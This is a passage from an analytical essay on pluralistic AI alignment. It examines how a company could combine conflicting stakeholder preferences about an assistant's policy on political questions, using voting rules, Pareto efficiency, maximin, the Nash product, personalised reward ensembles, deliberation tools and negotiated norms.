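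According to *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that utilitarianism and egoism were each coherent, but that practical reason as a whole was not, because it contained both and had no higher principle to decide between them. This may seem to favour the test, but the weights give the company a principle for deciding between the groups' rankings. It would lack one if it tried to follow each ranking separately.

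*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that if helping one ideal of alignment sets back another, no single ideal can unify them. The paper is about what researchers should aim at, not people's preferences, but the same reasoning would count against any aggregated target. The conclusion doesn't follow. Money spent on hospitals cannot go to schools, yet a government can have the single aim of doing the most good with its budget, and that aim helps it divide the money, even though it cannot give hospitals and schools everything that each could use.

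*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a stronger challenge, that conflicting utilities may leave no complete order of preference. This is correct if the company cannot compare one group's utilities with another's. It can then rank C above D, the careless version that every group likes less, but it has to leave A, B and C unranked. Any set of positive weights on the groups' utilities would produce a complete order, even though the groups would disagree as much as before. The incompleteness therefore comes from the lack of a common scale as well as from the conflict.

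The weights may be hard to defend, and poorly chosen weights make a target arbitrary or unfair, so the company might prefer to leave the gap open. The same paper criticises the usual way of collecting preference data because raters must pick a winner even if they find two responses incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look erratic. A target trained on such data may rank options that people would rather leave unranked.

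### Rules that conflict only in some circumstances

Philosophers have also distinguished conflict between moral rules from inconsistency. In 1980 Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is "some possible world in which they are all obeyable in all ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). McConnell gives the example of a teacher who has promised to meet a student and comes across an accident victim on the way. She cannot both keep the promise and help the victim, but her rules are consistent because she could obey them all in a world without accidents.

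Marcus's definition is close to the possible-world test from the last section, but it applies to rules instead of preferences. Under this definition, two people's wishes to have an apple each are consistent even when there is only one apple. A writer who infers incoherence from a shortage, or from the company running only one assistant, is using a much stricter definition.

However, consistency in Marcus's sense is little help to someone who has to act. A defence lawyer has duties to keep her client's secrets and to be candid with the court. If the client lies under oath, she can't fulfil both. McConnell observes that it would not help her to learn that the duties are compatible in a world where clients never commit perjury. He thinks philosophers who want to exclude moral dilemmas really want a theory that always guides action, not just a consistent one.

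*Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) argues that an adequate moral theory must rule out genuine dilemmas, in which someone ought to do each of two things and cannot do both. This argument supports the weighted sum at least as well as it supports the realizability test. Under the weighted sum, the company only has to choose an option with the highest total, and it can always do that when the list of options is finite.

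### Satisfied people and a circular ranking

So a target can be coherent even if its stakeholders cannot all be satisfied. The reverse can also happen, as noted in the section on voting. Suppose the three equal groups whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle each value their first choice at 10, their second at 9 and their third at 8.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Group 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
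| Group 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Everyone is well served whichever of the three policies the company chooses, and all three pass the threshold test with a minimum of 8. But the majority ranking is still cyclic.

Suppose the company starts with A and makes every change that a majority wants. Everyone loses 0.1 points with each change because they have to get used to a new assistant. Groups 2 and 3 vote to replace A with C, since each gains a point. Groups 1 and 2 then vote to replace C with B, and Groups 1 and 3 vote to replace B with A. The company is back at A, and everyone is 0.3 points worse off. A majority still prefers C to A, so the cycle would start again.

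The original example shows the opposite combination.

| Example | Does any policy give everyone at least 3? | Is the majority ranking consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Original three groups | No | Yes: C, then B, then A |
| Three groups in a cycle | Yes, all of them do | No |

The rule and the minimum are the same in both rows, so neither explains the difference. Joint satisfaction depends on how much people get from each option, which majority rule does not take into account.

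Even the strictest test doesn't guarantee a consistent target. Suppose the company adds a policy G, under which the assistant passes political questions to an independent guide, and everyone in the cycle rates it at 11, making it everybody's favourite. If the guide closes down, the company again has to choose among A, B and C, and the cycle returns. A target has to cover the options a system may face later as well as the ones it has today.

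A defender of the test can reply that the problem is majority rule. Adding up the utilities gives 27 for each of the three policies, which is a consistent result, a three-way tie. This is true, but the groups' preferences are the same under both rules, so the coherence of the target depends on which rule the company uses.

### What a shared favourite settles

The strict version of the test is useful because, if a policy passes it, each person likes all Pareto-efficient options equally. Suppose policy X is everyone's favourite, meaning that each person likes it at least as much as any other feasible option, and let Y be any Pareto-efficient option. Nobody prefers Y to X. If somebody preferred X to Y, then X would be better for someone and worse for no one, so Y would not be efficient. Everyone therefore likes Y exactly as much as X.

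So every rule that always picks an efficient option gives everyone their best option. The company can use any positive weights and any common scale, or skip the scale and take a vote. Different rules might pick different options, but each person would be indifferent between them. A rule that sometimes picks inefficient options can still go wrong. For example, a company that looks only at the lowest utility might choose an option worth 8 and 9 to two people over one worth 8 and 10, because the lowest utility is 8 in both. A trained reward model can also contradict a preference that everyone shares, as the section on training showed.

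Suppose the list of options is finite and no option is everyone's favourite. Take any efficient option Y. Somebody, say Ann, must prefer another option to Y. Among Ann's favourites, let Z be the one with the highest total utility for everybody else.

Z is efficient too. If another option were better than Z for someone and worse for no one, it would also be one of Ann's favourites and have a higher total for the others, which is impossible. Ann prefers Z to Y, and since Y is efficient, somebody else must prefer Y to Z. So any rule that chooses an efficient option favours some people over others, because there is always another efficient option that some would have preferred and others would not.

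The favourite test therefore shows whether the choice of aggregation rule matters. If people pass it, almost any sensible rule will do, and the disputes about scales, weights and voting rules don't matter. Otherwise, someone has to defend the choice. This is worth knowing before building a system, because it shows where a moral judgment enters. But making the test a condition of coherence would be strange, because developers could then use an aggregated target only when they hardly need a rule for aggregation.

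### Promises, rights and vetoes

The test has more force when people have claims as well as preferences. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that someone who can help only some of several equally needy people doesn't face a genuine dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on her help. If two customers want a shopkeeper's last apple, she wrongs neither by selling it to the other. If she has already taken money from both, she will break a promise whatever she does. The apple and the customers' desires are the same in both cases, but in the second she should have made sure she could satisfy both customers.

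A claim of this sort works as a constraint that an option either meets or violates, and nobody may trade it off against other gains. Suppose the company gives each group a veto, and the groups use their vetoes to impose three rules. The assistant must never refuse to answer, which excludes B; never give its own opinion, which excludes A; and never repeat a position that insults any group of people. On most questions the assistant can follow all three rules by choosing C and setting out the main positions. But when one of those positions is insulting, the third rule excludes C too, so every policy breaks a rule.

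Weights don't help here, because the rules don't allow trade-offs. A lottery doesn't help either, because every policy in it breaks a rule. The company has to change the rules or find a fourth policy, such as setting out the positions without the insult, if the groups would accept that as a fair account.

Engineers who design systems for several stakeholders face the same problem. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) proves that no system can fully meet an inconsistent set of stakeholder needs, because such a set contains some need and its negation, and nothing can meet both. The theorem is sound and applies when needs must be met in full, but it doesn't cover preferences that a system can satisfy to a degree. It also doesn't cover the company's problem, because the three rules don't contradict each other and clash only on certain questions.

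Logicians have developed better tests for such cases. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette 2017) describes one by Georg Henrik von Wright, who thought a rational rule-maker must intend people to be able to follow the rules. On his account, people must be able to meet all the requirements together, and to use any single permission while meeting them, but the permissions don't have to be compatible with one another. The company can permit the assistant both to give its opinion and to refuse, because nobody has to do everything that is permitted. It should therefore ask whether a group needs a requirement or would be content with a permission.

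Charles Hamblin's approach, which Payette also describes, takes account of time. Hamblin called a situation a quandary if every available action breaks a rule. Some sets of rules never lead to a quandary, while others do unless the agent makes the right choices beforehand. For example, the company might promise its subscribers an opinion whenever they ask for one, and promise an election regulator that the assistant will give no opinions in the month before a vote. It can easily keep both promises for most of the year, but the first subscriber to ask in that month puts it in a quandary. The company could have avoided this by wording the first promise more carefully.

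So a target's constraints do have to pass one version of the test. In every situation the system may reach, at least one feasible action must violate no constraint. This version is stricter than Marcus's definition, which requires only that some possible world be free of conflict. It is less strict than the favourite test because it ignores how much people like the permitted action.

A developer can avoid the test by replacing each constraint with a large penalty. If violating a constraint subtracts 1,000 points, the developer can always compare the options, even when all of them violate one. But then gains of 0.1 points each to 10,001 people can outweigh the violation of one person's right. Someone who believes in rights will object that the whole purpose of a right is to protect people from such sums.

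The developer could instead rank the constraints, so that the higher one always takes priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. First, any fixed ranking seems implausible, because preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but an important promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm. Second, a single constraint can conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. The duty to save a child applies equally to both, so ranking it against other duties cannot tell her which child to save.

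The fewer preferences a developer turns into constraints, the easier the test is to pass. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", under which people may adjust a model as long as they don't violate certain community values or rules. Only those shared rules then have to be compatible in every situation, while people's preferences within them may conflict.

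### Other tests for a target

If joint realizability is the wrong test for weighted preferences, a developer needs another way to tell a good target from a bad one. The least demanding requirement is that the target's ranking be consistent. Fullhart and Martinez's definition works well here because the ranking guides a single system. A cyclic majority ranking fails this requirement, as does a majority that accepts two principles but rejects their combination. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* argues that structural requirements on every target become more important when different stakeholders set different targets for their systems.

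A consistent target can still be terrible. "Always do what Group 3 likes best" yields a consistent ranking, and so does preferring options with lower total utility. Consistency within one system also doesn't guarantee that several systems will work well together. McConnell imagines two parents who have each promised a daughter a Cabbage Patch doll. Only one doll is left in town, and neither parent knows about the other. If each had a copy of an assistant that aimed to maximize total utility, both copies would correctly recommend buying the doll, and one parent would find it gone.

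McConnell says that a theory has internal harmony if it never gives one agent incompatible duties, and social harmony if it never gives several agents incompatible duties. He argues that a plausible form of utilitarianism lacks social harmony even if it has internal harmony. A theory that required only silence and celibacy might have both, but few people would want to live by it. In the doll case, letting the two assistants exchange information would be enough.

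The Pareto efficiency test excludes some consistent but terrible targets, such as the one that prefers low totals. It also resembles Fullhart and Martinez's definition when attitudes come in degrees. Confidence levels aren't simply true or false, but we can measure how far they are from the truth, so Fullhart and Martinez call a set of them incoherent if some alternative is more accurate in every possible world. Suppose someone is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 40% confident that it won't. If it rains, the squared errors add up to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and if it stays dry, to 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85. Confidence levels of 65% and 35% would give 0.245 and 0.845, which is more accurate in both cases, so the original levels are incoherent.

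If we replace possible worlds with people, and accuracy with utility, the definition rules out an option when some alternative is better for everybody. This is nearly the same as requiring Pareto efficiency. The analogy is loose, because Fullhart and Martinez compare the attitudes of one person and don't discuss populations. But it still raises a problem for defenders of the realizability test. Utilities come in degrees, so the graded version of the definition seems to be the right one to use. When the list of options is finite, at least one always passes that version, because no alternative can be better for everyone than the option with the highest total utility. A population would therefore always pass, however bitterly its members disagreed.

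**Justifiability to each person.** Policy A is Pareto efficient but gives more than half the people nothing, so its efficiency doesn't answer their complaint that the target isn't theirs. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people's preferences don't automatically combine into a coherent collective will, and that alignment is therefore a question of justified governance. It treats preferences as evidence about what a system should do, but not as the final standard. On that view, we might require the company to choose a policy it can justify to each group, including the ones that lose.

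One way to do this is to compare complaints. Let a group's complaint against a policy be the difference between what the policy gives it and what its favourite would have given it. With the original numbers, the complaints are:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own opinion | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B: refusal | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| C: main positions | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

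If the company makes the largest complaint as small as possible, it chooses A. It can tell Group 2 that any other policy would have given Group 1 an even larger complaint. But Group 2 could answer that what matters is how little it ends up with, and that nobody ends up with less than 2 under C. On the 0-to-1 scale, the largest complaints under A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0.8, so minimizing the largest complaint also favors C. Justifiability is probably the closest of these tests to what people want from a shared system, but the company still faces the same disputes about scales and fairness.

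A defender of the realizability test could reply that, whether or not the target is coherent, a system that gives some people nothing should not claim to act on their behalf, just as a lawyer should not claim to represent both sides of a lawsuit. This is a good objection to a company that has promised loyalty to each user, because that promise gives each user a claim on it. It has less force against a system that people understand to be impartial, since a judge can treat both sides fairly and still rule against one of them.

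The defender can then best express this concern as a demand for a minimum, as in the threshold test. Many people would accept that demand, but it is a principle of fairness, so the defender has to argue for the level of the minimum. The defender also has to explain what the system should do when no option reaches it, and declaring the target incoherent doesn't settle this.

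## What can be done when the preferences cannot all be met

When no policy gives every group its minimum, the company still has to adopt one. It can look for a fair compromise, give people separate assistants, help them reach agreement by talking, or ask them to agree on principles instead of policies.

### Maximin and the Nash product

Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off stakeholder does best. The Nash product multiplies everyone's utilities and chooses the option with the largest product. In the running example, A and B each give at least one group a utility of 0, so both score 0 under either rule. C scores 2 under maximin and 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 under the Nash product, so both rules pick C.

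The two rules also agree if the company may use lotteries and each group counts equally. Every lottery gives the groups average utilities that add up to 10. With a fixed sum, the product of the utilities and the smallest utility are both largest when the utilities are equal. Under either rule, the company therefore uses the lottery from the section on joint realizability, which gives each group 10/3.

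The Nash product favours equality less strongly than maximin. Halpern and colleagues apply it to their example from the section on training, in which one response gives everybody 2 and the other gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The first response ranks higher, because 2 × 2 = 4 is more than 3 × 1 = 3.

It also has the advantage of not needing a common unit. If the company rewrites Group 1's utilities as 1, 0 and 0.2, every product falls to a tenth of its former value, so the same lottery still has the highest one. Under maximin, Group 1 now counts as badly off, so the probability of A rises from 26% to 81%. A company that uses maximin therefore needs a reason for its choice of units.

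The Nash product needs a zero point, however, because it multiplies each party's gains over what it would get without a deal. The rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. The calculation above assumes that everyone gets 0 without a deal, perhaps because the company would withdraw the assistant. If Group 1 could instead commission its own assistant, worth 4 points to it, 6 points would be left to share. The product is largest when each group gains 2, so Group 1 gets 6 and the others get 2 each. If policy B is already in force and would remain so without a deal, there is nothing to bargain over, because any change would make Group 2 worse off.

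The bargaining rule makes sense between parties who can walk away. It is harder to defend for a company's users, because it gives more to those who need the assistant least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position. The company would then have to work out what starting position is fair, because the bargaining rule doesn't specify one.

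Counting people instead of groups changes the result again. To do this, the company raises each group's utility to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. If it uses only A, with probability a, and B, with probability b, the product is

(10a)^0.45 × (6b)^0.35 × (4b)^0.20 = a constant × a^0.45 × b^0.55

The product is largest when a = 0.45 and b = 0.55. Moving a little probability from A or B to C lowers the product slightly, so C gets none, even though it won among single policies. The table shows what each group would get.

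| Method | Policies | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, either rule | C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lottery, groups count equally, either rule | A 26%, B 37%, C 37% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Same, but Group 1 can get 4 alone (Nash product) | A 56%, B 22%, C 22% | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Lottery, people count equally (Nash product) | A 45%, B 55% | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Both rules can give one unusual person a lot of power. Suppose a single user rates C at 0.5 and D, the careless version of C, at 0.6. Maximin then picks D over C, although all three groups prefer C. The Nash product would pick C here, because the small losses D causes millions of people outweigh the small gain to one user.

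The Nash product, which multiplies everyone's utilities together, has a problem with Cederborg's example of Bob, who values one outcome and gives every other outcome 0. If the company must choose a single outcome, every outcome except Bob's has a product of 0, so Bob's wins even if everyone else values it at only 0.01. Allowing a lottery over outcomes mostly solves this. If there are a million people and everyone but Bob prefers the same alternative, the lottery with the highest product gives Bob's outcome a probability of about one in a million. That may be acceptable when the choice is about an assistant's tone of voice, but not if Bob's favourite outcome is a catastrophe.

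The case for maximin often starts from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles for society without knowing who they will be. But *Justice After Identity* points out that someone who maximises expected utility and has an equal chance of being anyone will choose as a utilitarian would. In the running example, that person expects 4.5 from A and 2.95 from C. To get maximin from the thought experiment, one must also assume that people would think only about the worst case.

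In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that when egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, the system must promote fair outcomes, which requires particular attention to its effects on the worst-off. His argument is more plausible for a system that allocates welfare payments than for one that decides how to discuss politics, where the worst-off group may only be mildly annoyed.

For political questions, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a version of maximin that uses approval rates instead of utilities. A developer asks people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that it may represent other views too. The developer then picks the answer whose lowest approval rate on any side is highest. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, and 65% and 62% approve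 of a second, the second wins because its lowest rate is 62% rather than 40%. The idea is modelled on Wikipedia's policy of writing from a "neutral point of view".

This would help the company word policy C but not choose between C and B, since people who want the assistant to refuse may agree that an answer is fair and still wish the assistant had refused. Somebody also has to decide which groups count as sides. If people who deny a well-established fact count as a side, an accurate answer may get a low score.

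Another option is to give each person a chance of getting what they want in proportion to the strength of their claim. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, uses this idea of fairness, which comes from Broome, to argue for randomness in algorithmic decisions. If everyone has an equally strong claim to their favourite policy, the company adopts A, B and C with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, and the groups get 4.9, 2.7 and 2.4 on average. The method suits scarce, indivisible goods such as a donated kidney. But preferring a policy does not by itself give someone a claim to it, so the company would need to explain why anybody is owed a particular policy from a chatbot.

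### Giving people separate systems

If each group had its own assistant that followed its favourite policy, the groups would get 10, 6 and 5. The average over the population would be 7.6, compared with 4.5 under the best shared policy.

Training a separate model for each user isn't practical, because one person provides too little data. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead learn a few reward functions from everyone's data and estimate how much weight each user gives them. One function might score an answer for frankness, another for caution and a third for breadth. A few comparisons could then show that a user cares mostly about frankness, and a small add-on would adapt the shared model to them.

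The danger of personalisation is that people will hear only what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues mention this worry, along with calls to limit personalisation. A person can also belong to one group when reading about taxes and another when reading about war, so a system that learns one set of weights for her will sometimes serve her badly.

A developer can also keep several reward functions without assigning them to individuals. In 2025 work described in their survey, Halpern and some of his colleagues fit a small collection of reward functions, called an ensemble, so that together they reproduce how people split on each comparison. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the three groups' comparisons, but an ensemble with one function for each group, weighted by the group's size, fits them exactly.

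The developer can then use the ensemble in different ways. The system might show users several answers side by side, combine them into one statement, let users choose, or draw one of the functions at random for each conversation. Drawing at random keeps the variety of views in the population visible in the system's answers. By contrast, a chatbot tuned hard on a single score would nearly always follow C. (Maximal lotteries would pick C every time too.)

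However, an ensemble can match people's comparisons without matching the people. Here are two ensembles that split the same way on every pair of policies:

| Ranking | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 45% | 10% |
| A, B, C | 0% | 35% |
| B, C, A | 35% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 55% |

The first ensemble describes the real groups. The second contains nobody who likes refusal best, so a company that used it would never offer Group 2 its favourite policy. Anonymous comparisons of these three policies can't distinguish the two ensembles. Comparisons on other questions might help, and recording which answers came from the same person would help more, as the section on training explains.

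The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Personal Universes* (2019) proposes an extreme form of separation, in which each person gets a simulated world built to suit them. Incompatible preferences would not have to be merged, and the hard problem of aligning one system with everybody would become many separate problems of aligning a world with one person. The proposal assumes that AI systems will be able to learn each person's values.

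Separate assistants, or separate worlds, satisfy everybody only if people care just about their own. If people also care about what others get, separation can leave a group worse off than a compromise would. Suppose, as in an earlier section, that 4 of the 6 points Group 2 gives to refusal come from people who don't want others to hear a machine's opinions. If Group 1 has an assistant that offers opinions, Group 2 gets only 2 points from having its own assistant that refuses to, compared with 3 under the shared policy C.

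Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of two risks when people each run an AI system for their own ends and those systems have large effects on outsiders. The users may all end up worse off, as when two countries build weapons because neither can trust the other, or some may profit at everyone else's expense.

Preferences can still conflict if each person gets a simulated world. The computers that run the simulations use energy and land in the shared world, so people could fight over who gets the larger simulation, much as Sarma's two people might fight over an apple. Many people also want to live with particular people and may not want convincing copies instead. A sadist's world might contain simulated victims, and if they can suffer, they are stakeholders too, with wishes that conflict with his.

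### Asking people to deliberate

The methods described so far take people's preferences as they are. But people sometimes disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, and researchers have used language models to help groups talk.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, which they described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one. The members criticise the chosen statement in writing, and the machine revises it.

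The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together during the process. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population showed a similar pattern. The preference for the machine's statements is modest, but a machine can mediate thousands of groups at once, which human mediators can't.

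It isn't clear how much of this agreement existed beforehand. The machine selects statements it predicts people will endorse, and vague statements are easier to endorse. Groups 1 and 2 might both accept that "the assistant should respect people's ability to think for themselves". Group 1 could take this to mean that adults can cope with hearing an opinion, and Group 2 that the assistant should not share its opinions. Nobody would have changed their mind about A or B, and the company would know no more than it did before.

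*Justice After Identity* describes a related danger, "alignment-induced consensus", in which training teaches a model to acknowledge all perspectives and recommend compromise. These answers sound wise, but a single moderate answer can hide that people fall into several camps with incompatible values. A researcher could test whether a group really agrees on a statement by asking each member separately to apply it to a few specific cases, and asking again some weeks later.

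It isn't always a fault for a conversation to produce the agreement. The deliberation has worked if Group 2 drops its objection because it learns that a chatbot's opinions hardly affect elections, but not if it gives in because it is tired or outnumbered. Measuring how far views moved doesn't distinguish the two cases, because views converge in both.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. They used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman explain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that such a process favours statements with support across different groups over those with the most votes in total. The researchers then trained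 a model on the result.

Suppose one cluster contains 70% of voters and another contains 30%. A statement supported by 90% of the larger cluster and 20% of the smaller gets 69% of all votes. A second statement, supported by 65% of each cluster, gets 65%. One could favour the second statement by multiplying the support in the two clusters, as the Nash product multiplies utilities. The first statement then scores 0.18 and the second about 0.42.

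The public's principles and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. So public input needn't make a model less capable. But Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that the participants agreed on anything as definite as values. The statements that won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Two people may vote for the same statement for different reasons, and a list of statements doesn't settle which should take priority in a given conversation.

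Their alternative is to ask people what they would pay attention to when making a choice. A chatbot interviews each participant about a particular request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants advice. The chatbot then turns the answers into short "values cards". Someone who calls herself pro-choice might say that the assistant should encourage the girl to make her own decision without pushing an agenda. Someone who values religious authority might want it to help her find people in her life with more experience. Although the two participants disagree about abortion, an assistant could easily do both.

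Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. The results form a "moral graph", which links each value to those that people judged wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest. The values ranked wisest often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had named them as experts in advance.

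These figures are encouraging for such a divisive topic, but they measure what people thought of the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work, so participants couldn't judge how an assistant built on the graph would treat them. The requests also concerned advice to one person, and the same participants might have been much less satisfied with a graph that decided whether abortion should be legal. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method is not best suited to conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses.

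The interviews may also shape what people say. Participants reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, which could mean that the chatbot helped them find their values or helped create them. Judgments about which value is wiser are still votes on pairs, so they could form a Condorcet cycle, with no value at the top.

### Agreeing on principles

Some philosophers would stop looking for a combined preference. Gabriel (2020) says that the main task is to identify fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) gives a fuller account, which Gabriel developed with Geoff Keeling. It holds that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process.

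Gabriel argues against two popular goals for AI systems, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". He thinks neither gives enough guidance when a system deals with many parties in many settings. In the running example, the goal of being helpful might lead an assistant to give Group 1 its opinion, while the goal of being harmless might lead it to refuse for Group 2's sake. He also thinks both goals have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. The last section used justifiability as a test for policies, but here it applies to the principles behind them and to how people arrived at those principles.

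*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the same idea to assistants that act for a user but also affect other people. Rules could set out what each party may claim, but somebody has to choose them. It argues that the rules should come from fair deliberation across society and that people should actively endorse them. It expresses hope that developers and others can create fairer and more participatory processes than those available so far.

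Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate a standard for each role that AI systems fill. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for instance, and an assistant should avoid harming outsiders while it helps its user. They don't think anyone will build a system that impartially serves all of humanity's preferences, because no developer has the incentive to and working out the best outcome for everyone would be far too complex. Under a negotiated standard, self-interested parties only have to accept limits that benefit them all. The standard is also easier to check, because a system has to obey a short list of constraints rather than estimate everyone's utilities.

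Negotiation can produce better options as well as choose among existing ones. Suppose the groups invent policy H, under which the assistant sets out the main positions and gives its own opinion, clearly labeled, only if the user asks. If the groups value H at 6, 4 and 4, each does better than under the lottery, which gave each 3.33. A company that only asked people to compare A, B and C would not learn that they all prefer H to the lottery.

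A standard can also protect a minority regardless of how many people are on each side. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto over a model that writes copyrighted stories, even though its users would enjoy it. They justify the veto either as a requirement of respect for other people or as a rule everyone would favour once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. But as the last section showed, the vetoes together must leave at least one permitted action in every situation.

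If people don't reach an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let developers use norms that people would have agreed to. Some reliance on hypothetical agreement is unavoidable, since no contract covers everything. But the developer has to guess what people would accept, so a company that predicts its users would have agreed to a policy has in effect chosen that policy itself. The prediction needs some outside check, such as asking a sample of users.

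Standards for an AI system may not be enough if the company that runs it has other aims. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. In their example, a person wants meaningful connection with friends. A social network records this as engagement, its managers count daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each stage keeps less of what the person wanted, and a recommendation system that serves the company perfectly may leave her scrolling late into the night.

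Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on the use of preferences, which leave out people's reasons. If one group wants free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants content moderation because it protects people's dignity and safety, the two could debate those reasons and perhaps find a rule that serves both. A preference model treats their disagreement like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues therefore want "thick models of value", which represent values together with their justifications and distinguish them from addictions and passing fads.

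The approach's proponents describe it as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. They want models to identify values that most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love or responsibility. But a small religious community may care deeply about something that most people regard as a superstition. If the majority decides what counts as a value, the community may lose its say before any negotiation begins.

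### Disagreement about what is fair

The Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), the introduction to a podcast interview, asks how we can choose a procedure when people disagree about what makes a procedure moral. In the running example, three familiar voting rules each pick a different group's favourite policy. If the groups know this, each will argue that the rule that picks its favourite is the fair one, and they will disagree about procedures just as they did about policies.

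Disagreement can also return after people have accepted some principles. Groups 1 and 2 could sign the same constitution and later find that they had meant different things by it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. He cites findings that in a substantial part of the data used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either response. A person or model then has to interpret them. Many of these interpretations appear only in the answers a model gives after its release, so an audit that uses a fixed set of other texts may miss them.

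Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* why expert judgment cannot easily resolve conflicts between preferences. If we knew which norms were correct, we could justify an AI system's behaviour by proving that it followed them. But reasonable people disagree about which norms are correct, and even about whether any are. Supporters of democratic methods hope to supply the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say.

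One argument for deciding by majority vote is that crowds are often right. Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could use the same theorem by voting among themselves. They also note that the theorem assumes there is a right answer, which is part of what people are unsure about.

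Steingrüber and Baum find it more promising to argue that a system whose norms people had no part in choosing may coerce them illegitimately. This argument requires showing that an AI system's norms can coerce its users, and that giving those users a vote would make the coercion legitimate. Someone who dislikes an assistant's policy can use a different assistant, if there is one. She has a much stronger complaint if one company controls the market. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

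Supporters of fair procedures can answer the objection by pointing out that people can choose a procedure before they know which questions it will decide. This is a better reply than claiming that everyone agrees on a procedure. If the three groups must adopt one voting rule for the next hundred questions about the assistant, and each expects to be the largest group on some questions and the smallest on others, none can easily tell which rule will favour it. They then have to compare the rules on more general grounds, such as how easy each is to manipulate. This is how many people come to accept elections that their side sometimes loses.

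The reply is weaker for a permanent minority, which expects to lose nearly every majority vote and so has good reason to insist on rights or a guaranteed minimum before accepting any vote. Whether to grant these is a moral question that the procedure can't settle. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people will agree more easily on some norms than on a single scale for comparing everyone's utilities. Aggregation also faces the same objection, since people disagree about weights, scales and voting rules.

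Because a procedure can produce bad results that nobody foresaw, people also need ways to change it. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that settling whose interests count removes only one source of misalignment. The designers may still give the system a poor measure of what people want, and people may be unable to see what it is doing. Even if all three groups agreed on policy C, the company might train the assistant to mention as many positions as possible, and users who don't know the subject couldn't tell that it had left out an important one. LaCroix compares this to predictive policing, where systems learn from biased arrest records and the communities they affect most have the least power to correct them. He therefore argues that institutions should keep reviewing how a system behaves, for whom it works well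 enough and what is given up, and that the people it affects should be able to contest the answers.
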